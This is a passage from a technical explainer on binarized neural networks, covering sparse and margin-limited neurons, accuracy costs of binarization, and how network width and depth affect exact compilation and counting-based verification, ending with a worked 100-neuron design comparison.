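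Some designs keep the weighted threshold and limit only the connections. In *TT-Sparse* (2026), each neuron selects k inputs and learns k weights and a constant, whereas an arbitrary truth table would require learning 2^k entries.

Elser and Lal get a similar limit from a margin, the minimum distance between a neuron's sum and 0. They scale a neuron's m weights so that their squares add up to m, and they require a margin of √(m/σ), where σ is a number the designer chooses. If flipping an input can change the output, the flip must move the sum from at least √(m/σ) on one side of 0 to at least that far on the other, so that input's weight is at least √(m/σ) in absolute value. The weight's square is then at least m/σ, and because all the squares add up to m, at most σ inputs can affect the output. With σ = 3, every neuron therefore copies one input or computes a simple gate such as AND, OR or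 a majority of three. The guarantee holds only if every pattern of each neuron's relevant inputs occurs during training.

### How much accuracy is lost

In experiments by Courbariaux and colleagues, binarization lowered accuracy by at most about 2.5 percentage points on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The loss is larger on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs with 1,000 classes. Benamira and colleagues report accuracies of 27.9% for the original BNN design, 41.6% for their own network and about 70% to 75% for later BNNs, while the best full-precision networks exceed 90%. They cite Bi-Real Net for the later BNNs, but its real-valued shortcuts prevent it from being encoded with counting constraints, so its accuracy does not show what an exactly checkable BNN can reach.

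Jia and Rinard trained small and large BNNs on the same data, although the large ones are also deeper. With BinMask and no adversarial training, the results were:

| Network | MNIST accuracy | Solving time | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 97.35% | 0.002 s | 55.22% | 0.003 s |
| Large | 98.94% | 2,595 s | 67.46% | 300 s |
| Large, with penalty on thresholds | 96.88% | 0.664 s | 63.18% | 1.4 s |

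On MNIST, the penalty lowered accuracy by more than the larger size had raised it, so the small network is the better choice if fast checking is required. On CIFAR-10, the large network with the penalty is still eight points more accurate than the small one.

Even these small networks have thousands of first-layer neurons, far too many for the counter construction. The most accurate network that Zhang and colleagues compiled had only 30 and reached 88.23% on MNIST. It also differs from the wide networks in depth and training, so width may not explain the whole gap in accuracy. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (2020) describes another method, which turns each neuron of a trained network into a small circuit, connects the circuits and compiles the result.

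No experiment described here compares both accuracy and compilation time across networks that differ only in first-layer width, for example with 5, 10 and 20 neurons. A designer who wants a complete diagram has to measure this trade-off on their own task.

### One budget of 100 neurons

Suppose a designer has 100 binary inputs, one output bit and 100 hidden neurons, and may leave out connections. The neurons could form one layer of 100 or twenty layers of 5.

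| | One layer of 100 | Twenty layers of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible first-layer connections | 10,000 | 500 |
| Parity of all inputs | Yes | No, needs at least 25 first-layer neurons |
| Equality of two 50-bit halves | Yes, 36 neurons are enough | No, needs at least 9 first-layer neurons |
| Combinations of counts per input bit | No useful limit | At most 345 million |
| The same, within ten flips of one input | No useful limit | At most 9.4 million |

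An auditor can count exactly how many of the 2^100 inputs give output 1 in the deep network. Only the counts for the current input bit have to be in memory, and they take about 5.5 gigabytes at 16 bytes per combination. For the wide network, the limit on the number of combinations exceeds the number of inputs. The tool by Zhang and colleagues failed on a network of this shape at six flips, although solvers can answer yes-or-no robustness questions about networks of this size.

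Most of the twenty layers are unnecessary, however, because a second layer of 16 neurons is enough to compute any yes/no function of the five first-layer bits. A network with layers of 5 and 16 neurons can therefore compute everything the twenty-layer network can, with 79 fewer neurons.

Widening the first layer and keeping its thresholds small would be better. Ten neurons with thresholds of at most 3 allow about 1.05 million combinations per input bit, far fewer than five neurons with thresholds near 50. Neurons with such small thresholds should have few connections to be useful. With six connections each, the ten neurons use at most 60 of the 100 inputs, so this design suits a task that can do without the other 40. If the task needs all 100 inputs and the audit covers only robustness near given images, the wide layer with many missing connections is the better choice.
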